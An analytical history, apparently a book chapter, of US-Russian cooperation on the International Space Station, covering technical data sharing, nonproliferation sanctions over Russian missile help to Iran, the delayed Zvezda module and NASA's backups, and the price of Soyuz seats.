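When a partner met its side of an exchange with finished hardware, as Russia did by giving ESA docking systems, it did not have to teach the recipient how to make it. Article 19 of the Intergovernmental Agreement (*Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station*, 1998) similarly requires partners to share the technical information needed to make the station work, but lets them withhold most of the rest.

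### What Article 19 requires

Each partner must hand over the technical data and goods needed to carry out its agency's duties. Both sides of a transfer have to agree that an item is necessary, so a partner can resist a request by disputing the need for it. Partners also do not have to transfer data in breach of national law, so American export rules prevail over the duty to share.

The partners normally share data about safety, interfaces (where their equipment meets) and integration (making the equipment work together) without restriction. If this work also requires detailed designs, manufacturing methods or software, the supplier must provide them on the same terms as other necessary data, but it can mark them as protected for export control or as commercial secrets. Through the marking, the supplier can limit the recipient to using the data for the station and require written permission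 before the recipient shares them with anyone except its own contractors. The recipient must write suitable conditions into its contracts.

Partners transfer classified data only if both sides agree. The supplier can insist on a security agreement first, and the recipient must protect the data at least as strictly as the supplier does. A partner that leaves the station must still protect whatever it received.

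Data that NASA sends to ESA count as sent to all the participating European states and ESA's station contractors, unless NASA specifies otherwise at the time. An American official who clears a drawing for ESA might therefore be clearing it for companies in eleven countries.

Other articles protect research. A partner that carries another partner's experiments on its spacecraft or transmits their results through its satellites must respect their confidentiality. Article 21 limits the use of secrecy laws against foreign inventors. For example, if a Japanese researcher invents something in the American laboratory, the United States cannot use its secrecy laws to stop her from filing for a patent in another partner state that keeps classified applications secret.

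### A power line between the segments

The power connection between the American and Russian segments shows how little two builders may need to know about each other's equipment. Under NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* with the Russian Space Agency, the American solar arrays were to average 75 kilowatts and the Russian power platform 19. The American segment distributes electricity at about 120 volts and Russian equipment uses 28 volts, so power passing between them has to go through a converter. The table lists what the engineers on both sides would have to know and what each side could keep private.

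| Part of the connection | Both sides must know | The maker can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Cable and plug | Size, position, and which pin carries what | How the maker produces the parts |
| Supply | Voltage, maximum current, permitted variation | The design of the solar cells and batteries |
| Faults | How fast the supply cuts off, and what a short circuit on one side does to the other | The circuits that detect the fault, if tests prove that they work |
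| Control | The commands, the readings and their format | The rest of the software |

The same memorandum required NASA to build an airlock that could work with both American and Russian spacesuits. NASA's engineers had to know the Russian suit's dimensions and how it connected to supplies, but not how to manufacture it.

The two agencies held joint reviews from the design stage until just before flight, and NASA agreed to post liaison staff in Russia and host Russian staff in the United States. The reviews let each side question the other's results without keeping its drawings.

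This approach is weakest on safety, because a description of how equipment behaves at the connection may not show how it could fail inside. NASA had this problem on Mir, when Norman Thagard could not pass on the station's electrical diagrams. Russia certifies its own segment of the International Space Station, so NASA still depends partly on Russian judgment about designs that NASA may not fully know.

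The difficulty has lasted. SpaceNews reported in April 2023 that coolant had leaked from a Soyuz and a Progress while they were docked. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, told Congress that transparency with Russia had not been a problem, but he could not tell whether the leaks came from a design fault or a production fault. The Russians may not have known either. In 2026 NASA and Roscosmos disagreed about the severity of air leaks in a tunnel on the Russian segment, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*. That June, five of the seven crew members sheltered in an American capsule while the other two prepared to make repairs. Sharing data may narrow such disagreements, but engineers can still interpret the same measurements differently.

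### Companies and licenses

Companies did much of the engineering, but Article 19 gave them weaker rights than it gave the agencies. When Boeing wanted to send data to Energia, for example, the transfer fell under national law. The governments promised only to make their best efforts to handle requests for such transfers quickly.

In the United States, the State Department controls exports of military technology, and the Commerce Department controls most civil technology that could have military uses. Under both sets of rules, showing controlled data to a foreign engineer can count as an export even if the meeting is in Houston. A company may first need a license or an approved agreement, and the government can attach conditions, such as limits on the topics or a monitor in the room.

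Under these rules, delays fell on the partner that needed the information. A European or Russian team waiting for an American license could ask NASA to press for a faster answer, but the treaty gave it no right to receive the data by a certain date. The partners had equal formal rights, since Russian and European law could also block a transfer, but American law affected every partner because NASA was responsible for integrating the whole station and all the others had to exchange data with it.

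Licensing covers knowledge that moves from one partner to another. It could not prevent Russian organizations from selling their existing knowledge to a country outside the partnership. Such sales had been one of Washington's main worries in 1993.

### Russian missile help to Iran

The Clinton administration had presented the partnership as one way to address that worry. In October 1993 the White House science adviser, John Gibbons, told a House subcommittee that the station talks had produced "a key understanding" on Russia's commitment to the Missile Technology Control Regime. Russia formally joined the regime in 1995, after limiting its rocket-engine sale to India.

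The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA’s Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008) summarizes reports that surfaced in 1996 of Russian organizations giving Iran training, test equipment, materials, machine tools, and guidance, engine and fuel technology for ballistic missiles. In early 1998 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, testified that Russian help had put Iran further ahead than analysts had estimated. A commission on the missile threat under Donald Rumsfeld said that year that this help had "greatly accelerated" Iran's program. Russia had also agreed in 1995 to finish a nuclear power reactor at Bushehr in Iran for at least $800 million, but that was an open contract between governments, separate from the missile transfers.

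Congress first tried to require sanctions through a bill that passed by large majorities. Clinton vetoed it in June 1998 because he thought it demanded too little evidence and left him no discretion. He then imposed sanctions on seven Russian organizations that Moscow had begun to investigate, which headed off an attempt to override the veto. Iran tested its medium-range Shahab-3 missile for the first time that summer, and reports of Russian assistance continued.

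The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 was the second attempt. It allowed sanctions without requiring them, and both houses passed it unanimously. Section 6 dealt with the station. James Sensenbrenner, chairman of the House science committee, explained in July 1999 that the section existed because organizations belonging to the Russian Space Agency had reportedly violated the missile regime. Congress had reason to think that station money was going to an agency whose organizations were helping Iran.

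Section 6 barred the US government from making payments connected with the station to the Russian space agency, to organizations under its control or to any other part of the Russian government. It covered payments after 1 January 1999. NASA had paid Russia about $800 million for station-related work between 1994 and 1998. The president could lift the ban only by determining three things:

- Russia's policy was to oppose proliferation to Iran.
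- Russia was showing a sustained commitment to finding and stopping transfers of missiles and weapons of mass destruction.
- Neither the space agency nor any organization reporting to it had made such a transfer for at least a year.

Neither Clinton nor George W. Bush made that determination. The Act did allow payments to prevent imminent death or serious injury aboard the station, along with a few other purchases. In 2000, Clinton used one of these exceptions to pay for equipment for an American propulsion module. His *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on a Payment* gave the required five days' notice and stated that the United States would receive goods worth the price.

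### Why Congress kept making exceptions

The ban became harder to keep in 2004, when Bush announced that the shuttle would retire in 2010. Russia expected payment for Soyuz lifeboats from 2006, and NASA would soon need Soyuz seats too. Because the president could not certify that Russia had met the conditions, NASA asked Congress to change the law.

| Year | Payments allowed before | How Congress passed the exception | Reason |
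|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 January 2012 | An amendment to the Act, which also extended its penalties to trade with Syria | Lifeboats, and crew transport once the shuttle retired |
| 2008 | 1 July 2016 | Part of a large spending bill | Each Soyuz took 36 months to build, so NASA had to order in 2008 for 2012 |
| 2013 | 31 December 2020 | Part of a law on liability for space launches | NASA had no crew vehicle of its own |
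| 2019 | 31 December 2025 | Part of a large spending bill | New American crew vehicles were late |

The Senate bill for the first exception, U.S. Congress' *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* (2005), opens with an intelligence finding that Russian entities were still supplying missile goods and know-how to Iran and other countries in the second half of 2003. Critics asked whether allowing payments would encourage more sales, and supporters replied that the exception was temporary and limited to the station. The final law also required the president to report to Congress which Russian organizations received payments. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told The Washington Times (2005) that the law showed a "continuing commitment to nonproliferation objectives." That description is generous, because the law removed a penalty while the conduct being penalized continued. But it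 also broadened the Act to cover Syria, and Congress added North Korea in 2006.

The 2008 exception nearly failed because Russia invaded Georgia that August, a matter unrelated to Iran. SpaceNews reported that Nelson, then a senator and the exception's main supporter, declared its chances all but dead. On 22 September Barack Obama, then a senator running for president, wrote to congressional leaders urging them to pass it, and Bush signed it eight days later. To reassure American companies that it would buy cargo flights from them, NASA left Russian Progress cargo ships out of its request. According to *Despite Waiver, NASA To Stop Using Russian Cargo Vehicle*, NASA insisted that it could not have signed a new deal for Soyuz capsules without the exception.

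By December 2019 NASA expected to have American crew vehicles soon, but repeated delays had made it nervous about losing access to Soyuz. A Senate committee had approved extending the exception that let NASA buy Soyuz seats until the end of 2030. *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing* reports that Congress instead used the spending bill to extend the exception for five years.

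SpaceNews reported that NASA needed another extension of the exception in 2023, even though by then it had stopped buying seats and was exchanging them with Roscosmos without payment. The likely reason is that the wording U.S. Congress adopted in 2005 covers payments "in cash or in kind," and a seat for a cosmonaut in exchange for an astronaut's seat could count as a payment in kind. In July 2026 the two agencies agreed to continue the seat swaps through 2030.

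### Whether the station kept Russian expertise at home

The 1993 bargain failed as a guarantee against missile exports. Reports of Russian help to Iran appeared within three years, while NASA was still paying Russia, and some of the suspected organizations belonged to the Russian agency that received the money. One could still make the weaker claim that Russia would have exported more without the station.

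The payments give that claim some support. NASA's $800 million averaged about $160 million a year when the Russian government was short of money, and some of it went to Energia and Khrunichev, which had the relevant skills. But the contracts do not show how many engineers would otherwise have left, or how many of those would have worked for a foreign missile program. Keeping engineers employed in Moscow also does not stop their employer from selling drawings or training foreign visitors.

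The timing shows no clear effect either. American officials and intelligence agencies reported Russian missile help to Iran in the mid-1990s, when NASA was paying; in 2003, when Section 6 barred most payments; and in 2006, after Congress had allowed them again. If station money had been the main influence on exports, the reports should have changed noticeably between these periods. But they do not give amounts, so the help could have risen or fallen sharply without the public record showing it. The 2006 intelligence report also refers only to "Russian entities," so organizations with station contracts cannot be compared with those without them.

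During the same years, the United States also imposed sanctions, and Russia joined the missile regime and gained access to the commercial launch market. After details of Iran's secret nuclear work emerged, Russia cooperated more closely with other governments, insisting on international safeguards for the Bushehr reactor and the return of its spent fuel. It would be a mistake to credit the station for this cooperation, because it concerned nuclear material and coincided with continued reports of missile exports.

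American policy also meant the same money to keep Russian engineers from working for other buyers and to restrain the Russian space agency, which could lose it. These purposes conflicted, because cutting off the payments, as the US did in 1999, also removed whatever protection they provided. The threat worked only if NASA could stop paying. It could while it was buying extra services and hardware, but after the shuttle retired in 2011, stopping would have left American astronauts with no way to reach the station.

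## The late Russian service module and NASA's backup plans

NASA depended on Russia long before the shuttle retired. The station could not hold a permanent crew until Russia delivered the Zvezda service module, which would house the first crews, steer the station and keep it in orbit. GAO reported in 1999 that Zvezda would also provide life support for all the early modules. NASA's own habitation module, which it later canceled, was years from flying. Any delay to Zvezda therefore also delayed the first crew and the American laboratory.

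A long delay could also endanger hardware already in orbit. Zarya, the tug originally called the FGB, could steer and reboost the first few pieces, but only for a limited time. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* that NASA and the Russian Space Agency signed in January 1998, Zarya was to launch in June 1998 and Zvezda six months later, in December. The partners would be ready to keep a crew aboard from January 1999, and the American laboratory would follow in May.

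### Why Zarya flew first

Russian companies built both Zarya and Zvezda, and Russian rockets launched them, but NASA paid for Zarya, so it counts as an American element. Zvezda was the first major element that Russia had to finance itself.

Paying for Zarya also gave NASA more oversight. According to GAO, a contract governed the quality of the work, and NASA's prime contractor, Boeing, could survey the work and watch tests in Russia. For Zvezda, NASA relied on agreements and protocols between the two space agencies.

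Zarya launched on 20 November 1998, a year later than first planned, and much of that delay was due to the service module, Zvezda. In February 1997 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, told the House science committee that the first launch might have to wait because Russia was behind on a critical part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Woes May Delay Work on Space Station*. NASA then moved the start of assembly from November 1997 to no later than October 1998, AIP reported. If Zarya had launched on the original date, it would have waited much longer for Zvezda.

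The contrast between Zarya and Zvezda suggests that Russian industry lacked money more than skill. The comparison is not conclusive, because Zvezda was more complicated, with living quarters and life support, and Boeing was supervising work on Zarya.

### From April 1998 to July 2000

NASA had been increasingly worried about Russian funding since late 1995. The table shows how the expected launch date for Zvezda moved.

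| Date of forecast | Expected launch |
|---|---|
| Original plan | April 1998 |
| June 1997 | December 1998 |
| September 1998 | Spring 1999 |
| August 1999 | November 1999 |
| March 2000 | July 2000 |

Energy Daily reported in May 1998 that the Russian government was more than $340 million behind on payments needed to complete Zvezda and had not paid its space workers that spring. Russia's economy collapsed later that year. The Russian Space Agency told NASA it had no money left to finish its components, according to AIP's *Congress Responds to NASA Request on Space Station* (1998). Scientific American's *Missed Deadlines* reported that some observers thought the whole project was in jeopardy.

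In his *Opening Statement* to the House science committee in October 1998, the space writer James Oberg said that Russia's failure to keep its promises was not a temporary problem. He warned that Russia's recent record with other spacecraft cast doubt on its latest assurance that Zvezda was "almost finished."

Zvezda was to fly on a Proton, Russia's heavy launcher, but Protons carrying other spacecraft failed in July and October 1999. Russia had only one service module, so it could not risk a launch until engineers had dealt with the fault. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, attributed that year's delays to trouble preparing Zvezda and its rocket, and to wiring problems that had held up the American shuttles. Lack of money therefore explains the early delays better than the last one.

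Zvezda launched on 12 July 2000, 27 months after the original date and 19 months after the date in the memorandum. It docked two weeks later, and a Progress cargo ship refueled it on 8 August. The first long-term crew arrived in November.

### What NASA built and bought

NASA's 1997 recovery plan had three steps, which GAO described to the Senate that June. First, NASA would rearrange the schedule and prepare temporary propulsion in case Zvezda arrived up to a year after the new date. This would cost $250 million to $300 million through fiscal 1998. Second, if Russia never delivered Zvezda, NASA could permanently replace the module's power, control and living quarters, at an initially estimated cost of $750 million. Third, the United States and its other partners would take over most of Russia's continuing duties, such as resupply. NASA had not estimated the cost of this step.

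By August 1999 NASA had revised the plan and expected to spend about $1.2 billion. The items in the table come to $1.15 billion.

| Protection against Russian failure | Estimate in August 1999 |
|---|---|
| Interim Control Module and changes to Zarya, to cover further delay | $261 million |
| American propulsion module, for permanent reboost and attitude control | $540 million |
| Shuttle changes, to improve its ability to reboost the station | $90 million |
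| Carriers for dry cargo on the shuttle | $100 million |
| Payments to Russia in 1998 and 1999 | $160 million |

The Naval Research Laboratory, a US Navy research center in Washington, adapted a spacecraft it had already flown on a Titan IV rocket to make the Interim Control Module, according to the laboratory's release *NRL Revamping Control Module for NASA Space Station* (1997). A shuttle would carry the module to the station, where its five metric tons of propellant would last at least a year. FlightGlobal put its cost at $210 million. The module could have kept the station's first modules in orbit, but it had no living quarters for a crew.

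*Working with Nuts Running Loose* (Graham, 2013) describes the project as seen by NASA's senior manager at the laboratory. NASA called the module an "insurance policy" and at first planned to use the old spacecraft almost unchanged, but nobody put this in a written agreement. The requirements kept changing with the political situation, and the team built, tested and certified parts that it never used.

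Graham recalls finishing the module just before NASA mothballed it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Space Station Propulsion Module* (2001) instead calls it partially completed and says NASA would have needed about 24 months to prepare it for launch. The two accounts may describe different versions, since NASA ordered changes after Zvezda began working so that the module could cover a shortage of Progress ships. NASA put the module in storage in October 2000, which saved $100 million.

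NASA began studying ways to replace Russian propulsion soon after Russia joined, but it did not start the American propulsion module project until October 1998. Boeing proposed a module that would refuel from propellant left over in visiting shuttles. In *Learning from Systems Failure*, Davis (2002) pointed out to colleagues at NASA that the United States had never done this before. Boeing's cost estimate rose from $331 million in October 1998 to $479 million four months later, and to $744 million by April 2000.

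GAO traced much of the trouble to haste. NASA thought it would need the backup module by early 2002 if Zvezda never flew, so it accepted Boeing's design before settling the technical requirements. It also ordered about $40 million of parts that took a long time to make. Engineers then found that the tunnel through the module was too narrow for the crew and that much of the shuttle hardware could not last the required 12 years. The design failed a review in December 1999, and the planned launch slipped almost two years, from August 2002 to July 2004.

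NASA stopped work on 31 July 2000, six days after Zvezda docked. The inspector general reported that NASA had spent $97 million. GAO reported that it had obligated about $135 million, which includes commitments not yet paid. In September NASA chose a simpler design that would return to Earth about once a year for fuel and maintenance. The inspector general estimated its lifetime cost at $1.56 billion and found it no longer worth building, because Zvezda's arrival had removed the main risk. NASA canceled it in March 2001.

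Russian hardware could have covered a shortage of propulsion more cheaply or quickly. NASA's station manager thought a Progress might cost $20 million to $30 million, including launch. The station needed an average of seven metric tons of propellant a year and each Progress could deliver two, so six years' supply would have taken 21 ships and cost at most about $630 million. A second FGB, which Khrunichev had built as a spare, could have been ready in 12 to 18 months, but NASA rejected it because using it would still have meant depending on Russia. Buying extra Progress ships would have had the same drawback, and the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 barred most such payments.

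In September 1998 NASA sought permission to send Russia up to $660 million over four years, including $60 million immediately. It paid the $60 million that year to help finish Zvezda and the Soyuz and Progress ships. In return, NASA received 4,000 hours of Russia's crew research time, plus storage space in the Russian segment. GAO reported that NASA valued the time at about $11,000 an hour, based on what it had paid on Mir. At that rate the hours were worth $44 million, leaving about $16 million for the storage.

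Russia was selling part of its future use of the station to pay for finishing the hardware that had earned it that use. NASA checked Russian contracts and payment records and said it found no misuse of the money, but GAO did not verify that finding. For 1999, NASA planned to spend another $100 million, possibly on a Soyuz, a virtual reality trainer and training mockups. Goldin said he would first assess Zvezda's launch date, Russia's plans for Mir and the state of Russia's other station hardware.

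### Why the threat to go on alone was weak

NASA could not credibly threaten to replace Russia soon, because none of its backups could do everything Zvezda did. The NASA Office of Inspector General noted that NASA had not designed the station to survive a complete loss of Zvezda's functions. The American propulsion module was to sit at the front of the station, but the best place for raising the orbit was the back, where Zvezda was. The whole station would have had to turn around before the American engines could raise its orbit effectively, and this would have used about 10 percent more fuel. Under Boeing's original design, NASA would have needed a second propulsion module to be fully independent of Russia. None of the replacement hardware NASA was building in 1999 included living quarters.

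NASA's position weakened once assembly began. In December 1998 a shuttle crew joined Unity, an American connecting module, to Zarya. NASA then had hardware in orbit that needed another module to take over from Zarya, and it risked losing that hardware if it withdrew.

The threat also had little effect on the people who controlled the money. The Russian Space Agency could not finish Zvezda until the government paid for it, however much the agency wanted to stay in the partnership. A threat to exclude Russia would have worked only if the government valued its place on the station more than its other uses for the money. Some of that money went to Mir, which gave Russia its own station as long as it kept flying. NASA considered it extremely difficult for Russia to support launches to both stations.

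Depending on Zvezda also made it harder for NASA to insist on its own standards. GAO reported that the module lacked enough protection against orbital debris and might stop working if it lost air pressure. NASA planned to grant a waiver and add shielding in orbit, about three and a half years after launch. It estimated a less than 10 percent chance that debris would penetrate the module before then.

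Zvezda was also expected to be noisy, at 70 to 75 decibels, even though NASA had already relaxed its limit from 55 to 60. GAO's Allen Li said in March 2000 that the lack of NASA's safety approval was an obstacle to the July launch, according to the Las Vegas Sun. NASA could in principle have refused that approval, but another delay would have hurt its own program too. Some of the flaws came from different design traditions, and Russia argued that years of flying Mir had shown its designs were sound.

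There is little sign that the backups made Russia deliver faster. NASA began work on the Interim Control Module in early 1997, and Zvezda launched more than three years later, 19 months later than NASA had forecast in June 1997. A backup could have made the American threat more believable, but it could also have reduced the pressure on Russia by making delay less harmful. The dates don't show whether either happened. The $60 million probably helped more because it eased the shortage of money, although nobody can tell how late Zvezda would have been without it.

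The backups worked better as insurance, but the protection was incomplete. In 2000 NASA expected to have the Interim Control Module ready that December, five months after Zvezda's launch. If the Proton rocket had failed in July, Zarya would have had to keep working until then, and even with the module the station would have had no living quarters. The module still offered protection against a launch accident, which could have destroyed Zvezda even if Russia had funded it fully and on time.

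### The dispute in Congress

James Sensenbrenner, chairman of the House science committee, led the critics. When NASA announced the first delays in 1997, he began his statement with "I told you so," AIP reported. By then congressional officials wanted NASA to be ready to proceed without Russia. In the House Science Committee's *Sensenbrenner Rebukes Administration for Space Station Failures* (1998), he recalled that the administration had asked his committee to fund the Interim Control Module in case Zvezda was late.

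The House Science Committee held three hearings on the station's problems in the summer of 1998. In June, members were unhappy but determined to continue, according to AIP's *House Science Committee on Space Station* (1998). In August, according to AIP's *Science Committee Hears Administration Plans for Space Station* (1998), they challenged the new White House budget director, Jacob Lew, over the administration's "wait-and-see" attitude to Russia.

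NASA's request to pay Russia intensified the dispute. Sensenbrenner objected that American taxpayers would be paying for NASA's mistake while Russia kept its status as an equal partner. "We need to take the Russian government out of the critical path now," he said on 7 October, according to AIP's *Two House Science Committee Hearings on NASA Issues* (1998). Oberg said at the same hearing that NASA was overestimating what large amounts of cash would achieve.

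Supporters of the partnership wanted to keep Russia in the program and get the module finished. At a later U.S. House hearing, one speaker was disappointed by the delay but said it had given NASA time for more testing. The speaker planned to travel to Russia to urge it to remain a full participant. Even a statement critical of Russia, printed by AIP in 1998, conceded that finishing the existing design without Russia would be "nearly impossible."

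The critics were right that NASA had started too late. One of its centers had proposed building a propulsion module in 1996, two years before NASA began the Boeing project. But by October 1998, NASA had no quick way to do what Sensenbrenner wanted. The Interim Control Module was about two years from flying, and the propulsion module was almost four years away, even on Boeing's optimistic schedule. Paying Russia, which he opposed, was the fastest option left. When Zvezda launched in July 2000, Sensenbrenner welcomed it in a statement from the House Science Committee (2000).

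### What the delay cost

By November 1997 the delay had cost NASA at least several hundred million dollars, according to GAO. NASA never spent the full $1.2 billion in its 1999 plan, because it stopped work on both the Interim Control Module and the propulsion module. NASA also moved $110 million from the station's research budget to help pay for the backups. It expected to replace the money later, but thought it might have to postpone some experiments.

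NASA's estimate for developing the station rose from $17.4 billion to $24–26 billion by 1999, but Russia was responsible for only part of the increase. Boeing alone expected to overrun its contract by $986 million. Davis blamed Zvezda for most of the station's delay, though this may also be too simple. The American laboratory arrived in February 2001, 21 months after the memorandum's target date. It had to wait for Zvezda, so its late arrival does not show whether it would otherwise have been ready on time.

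GAO's figures cover only American spending, not the costs to Europe, Japan and Canada. These partners' elements came later in the assembly sequence, so an early delay could leave them paying for teams and storage for longer. Europe also had a direct interest in Zvezda because it had supplied the module's computers and was designing its ATV cargo ship to refuel the module. If Russia had failed completely, NASA planned to ask the allies to help take over Russian duties. The delay did save Europe money in one way, because its share of the common costs began only with Columbus.

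## American reliance on Soyuz, 2011 to 2020

On 1 February 2003, less than three years after Zvezda reached orbit, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. NASA grounded the other shuttles until July 2005, which left Russian spacecraft as the only ones able to keep the station occupied. Assembly stopped because only the shuttle could carry the remaining American, European and Japanese modules. The station's three residents came home that spring in a Soyuz, and the partners cut the crew to two to save water and other supplies. Every new resident crew went up on a Soyuz while the shuttles were grounded. Pike had argued in 1993 that a Russian route would let crews keep flying after a shuttle accident.

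In January 2004 President George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttle after it finished the station, expected in 2010, and to spend the money on a return to the Moon. NASA was to fly a crew in a new capsule by 2014, so the plan always included a gap of up to four years between the two vehicles. Bush also told NASA to look for commercial transport to the station. NASA opened an office for this in 2005 but did not make its first awards for crew vehicles, $50 million split among five companies, until February 2010. The government later canceled Ares I, the rocket for the new capsule.

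The last shuttle landed in July 2011. The American company SpaceX first launched astronauts on its Crew Dragon spacecraft on 30 May 2020, according to NASA. For almost nine years between those dates, NASA chaired the station's boards but could send people to the station only on Russian spacecraft.

### What NASA paid

NASA began buying seats in 2006, after Congress made its first exception to the ban on payments to Russia. The table uses figures from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016), which covers every seat NASA had contracted for by then, including seats for later years. The averages are calculated from the other two columns.

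| Launch year | Seats | Total cost | Average per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 4 | $94 million | $23.5 million |
| 2009 | 6 | $151 million | $25.2 million |
| 2010 | 6 | $159 million | $26.4 million |
| 2011 | 6 | $224 million | $37.4 million |
| 2012 | 6 | $306 million | $51.0 million |
| 2013 | 6 | $335 million | $55.8 million |
| 2014 | 6 | $362 million | $60.3 million |
| 2015 | 6 | $365 million | $60.8 million |
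| 2016 | 6 | $424 million | $70.7 million |
| 2017 | 5 | $382 million | $76.3 million |
| 2018 | 7 | $568 million | $81.1 million |
| Total | 64 | $3.37 billion | $52.6 million |

NASA then bought five seats from Boeing for $74.7 million each and two from Roscosmos for $86 million each. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) puts the total by July 2019 at 70 seats and about $3.9 billion, one seat fewer than the purchases described here. The office later reported a peak price of as much as $90 million per seat, probably for a purchase made after that audit.

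Energia, the maker of the Soyuz, gave Boeing the rights to seats on the spacecraft as part of a settlement over their failed joint venture to launch rockets from a platform at sea. Boeing was late in finishing its own capsule for NASA, and it sold the agency the Soyuz seats as a substitute.

NASA bought some of the Soyuz seats for European, Japanese and Canadian astronauts. It had promised to carry them as part of its barter deals, when it expected the shuttle to fly for the station's whole life. As SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Inspector General Doubts Routine Commercial Crew Flights Before Late 2018* explains, NASA still owed them the rides after it retired the shuttle, so it had to pay Russia cash to fly them.

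### How much of the increase was monopoly pricing

The price rose about 285 percent, from $21.3 million in 2006, the lowest in the series, to $81.9 million in the August 2015 contract. The 2016 audit mistakenly gives the increase as 384 percent, which is the later price as a percentage of the earlier one. In 2018 NASA paid $86 million, roughly four times the 2006 price.

Inflation explains little of this increase. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2006 and 2018, which would have raised the price of a $21.3 million seat to less than $27 million. Russian inflation was much higher, but the ruble lost about 40 percent of its dollar value in 2014 alone, which made Russian labor and parts cheaper in dollars. NASA agreed to the $81.9 million price in 2015.

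Seat prices are harder to adjust for added services. NASA's contracts covered training in Russia, launch preparation, and recovery after landing as well as the flight, and the package may have changed from one contract to the next. The inspector general's series does not give separate prices for these services.

Russia also had to build more spacecraft. When NASA bought only one or two seats a year, those seats were on spacecraft Russia was already flying to replace the station's lifeboat. After the crew grew to six in 2009, Russia flew four Soyuz a year, and NASA's six seats filled the equivalent of two. NASA was already buying six seats a year in 2009 and 2010, at about $26 million each, so although the extra spacecraft might have justified a higher price, they don't seem to explain why it nearly doubled between 2010 and 2012, the first full year without the shuttle. A Soyuz took about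 three years to build, so the two sides had to settle the 2012 price around 2009, when everyone knew the shuttle would be retired.

The timing of the price increases suggests that Russia was using its market power. If the 2010 price had risen only with American inflation, the 42 seats for 2012 to 2018 would have cost NASA about $1.2 billion instead of $2.7 billion. The $1.5 billion difference is a rough ceiling on what Russia's market power cost NASA. The actual cost was probably lower, because the difference also includes any extra services and any real growth in Russia's costs.

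The Russian price was roughly comparable to the American alternatives. In 2019 NASA's inspector general estimated that a seat would cost about $55 million from SpaceX and $90 million from Boeing, excluding what NASA was paying the companies to develop their vehicles. SpaceX's contract was then worth $2.5 billion, including development, and covered 24 seats on regular missions. That works out to about $104 million a seat, more than NASA ever paid for a seat on Soyuz. The average falls as Dragon makes more flights, but NASA could not have justified the program on the price of the first 24 seats alone.

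### Why the gap lasted almost nine years

NASA originally aimed to fly commercial crews in 2015, and it blamed Congress for the delay. In an April 2014 statement, printed in CBS News' *Space station exempt from ban on NASA-Russia contact* (2014), it presented the choice as fully funding American launches or continuing to send millions of dollars to Russia. The budget figures only partly support NASA's explanation. The second column below shows the funding planned for the program in the fiscal 2011 budget request, and the third shows what the White House later requested each year.

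| Fiscal year | Plan in the 2011 request | Request for that year | Provided by Congress | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $500 million | $500 million | $321 million | 64% |
| 2012 | $1,400 million | $850 million | $397 million | 47% |
| 2013 | $1,400 million | $830 million | $525 million | 63% |
| 2014 | $1,300 million | $821 million | $696 million | 85% |
| 2015 | $1,200 million | $848 million | $805 million | 95% |
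| 2016 | – | $1,244 million | $1,244 million | 100% |

From 2011 to 2015, Congress gave the program $1.1 billion less than the White House requested. The requests themselves were almost $2 billion below the original plan, because the White House budget office had cut them and spread the money evenly over the years. The office may have asked for less because it expected Congress to refuse more, but the administration still accounted for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the plan and what NASA received.

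Members of Congress had reason to be cautious because NASA had not estimated the program's cost year by year, so they could not tell how much public money it needed. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Commercial Crew Program* (2013) acknowledges that this was difficult to estimate, because the companies were sharing the costs and had different designs. It also finds that each year's funding cut had added roughly a year of delay. Low funding was especially harmful early on, because the companies had to postpone work on critical technology until it was harder to fit into the design.

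Technical problems became the main cause of delay after NASA awarded the final development contracts in September 2014. Boeing's capsule was too heavy, and vibration during launch threatened to damage it. SpaceX switched from landing its capsule on the ground to landing it in water, then had to keep it from taking on too much water. In June 2018 a Boeing escape engine leaked fuel and caught fire during a test. In April 2019 a SpaceX Dragon capsule exploded on a test stand a few weeks after returning from the station, and three of the company's parachutes failed in a drop test. NASA was also slow to review the companies' reports on possible hazards. Its target was eight weeks per report, but the companies said some reviews took six months.

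Each year of delay meant buying six more Soyuz seats, which cost $491 million at the 2015 price. The inspector general calculated that NASA could have avoided paying Russia close to $1 billion for 2017 and 2018 if American flights had begun on time. That is nearly as much as the $1.1 billion that Congress withheld, but it is not a net saving, because NASA would have had to buy American seats instead. Replacing the twelve Soyuz seats it bought for those two years would have cost about $660 million with SpaceX or $1.1 billion with Boeing, at the 2019 estimates. Even with full funding, the companies might not have flown in 2015, given the faults they later found.

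Urgency also gave an American supplier bargaining power. NASA feared an 18-month gap in flights around 2019 and in 2016 began negotiating with Boeing for shorter production times on four missions. Without asking SpaceX for an offer, NASA agreed to pay $287 million above the prices in Boeing's fixed-price contract, partly to keep Boeing in the program. The 2019 audit questioned $187 million of the increase and found that the projected gap resulted largely from NASA's assumptions, which left out the Soyuz seats it was about to buy from Boeing.

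### Sanctions and the trampoline

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014, when Soyuz was the only way for crews to reach the station. On 2 April NASA suspended most of its contact with the Russian government over what it called the violation of Ukraine's sovereignty. collectSPACE (2014) reported that the ban covered NASA staff travel to Russia and visits by Russian officials. But NASA exempted the station, the part of the relationship that mattered most to both countries. NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, said that relations with Roscosmos were still "good" and "healthy," according to The Space Review. A Russian instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars also kept working, because the scientists involved were not government officials.

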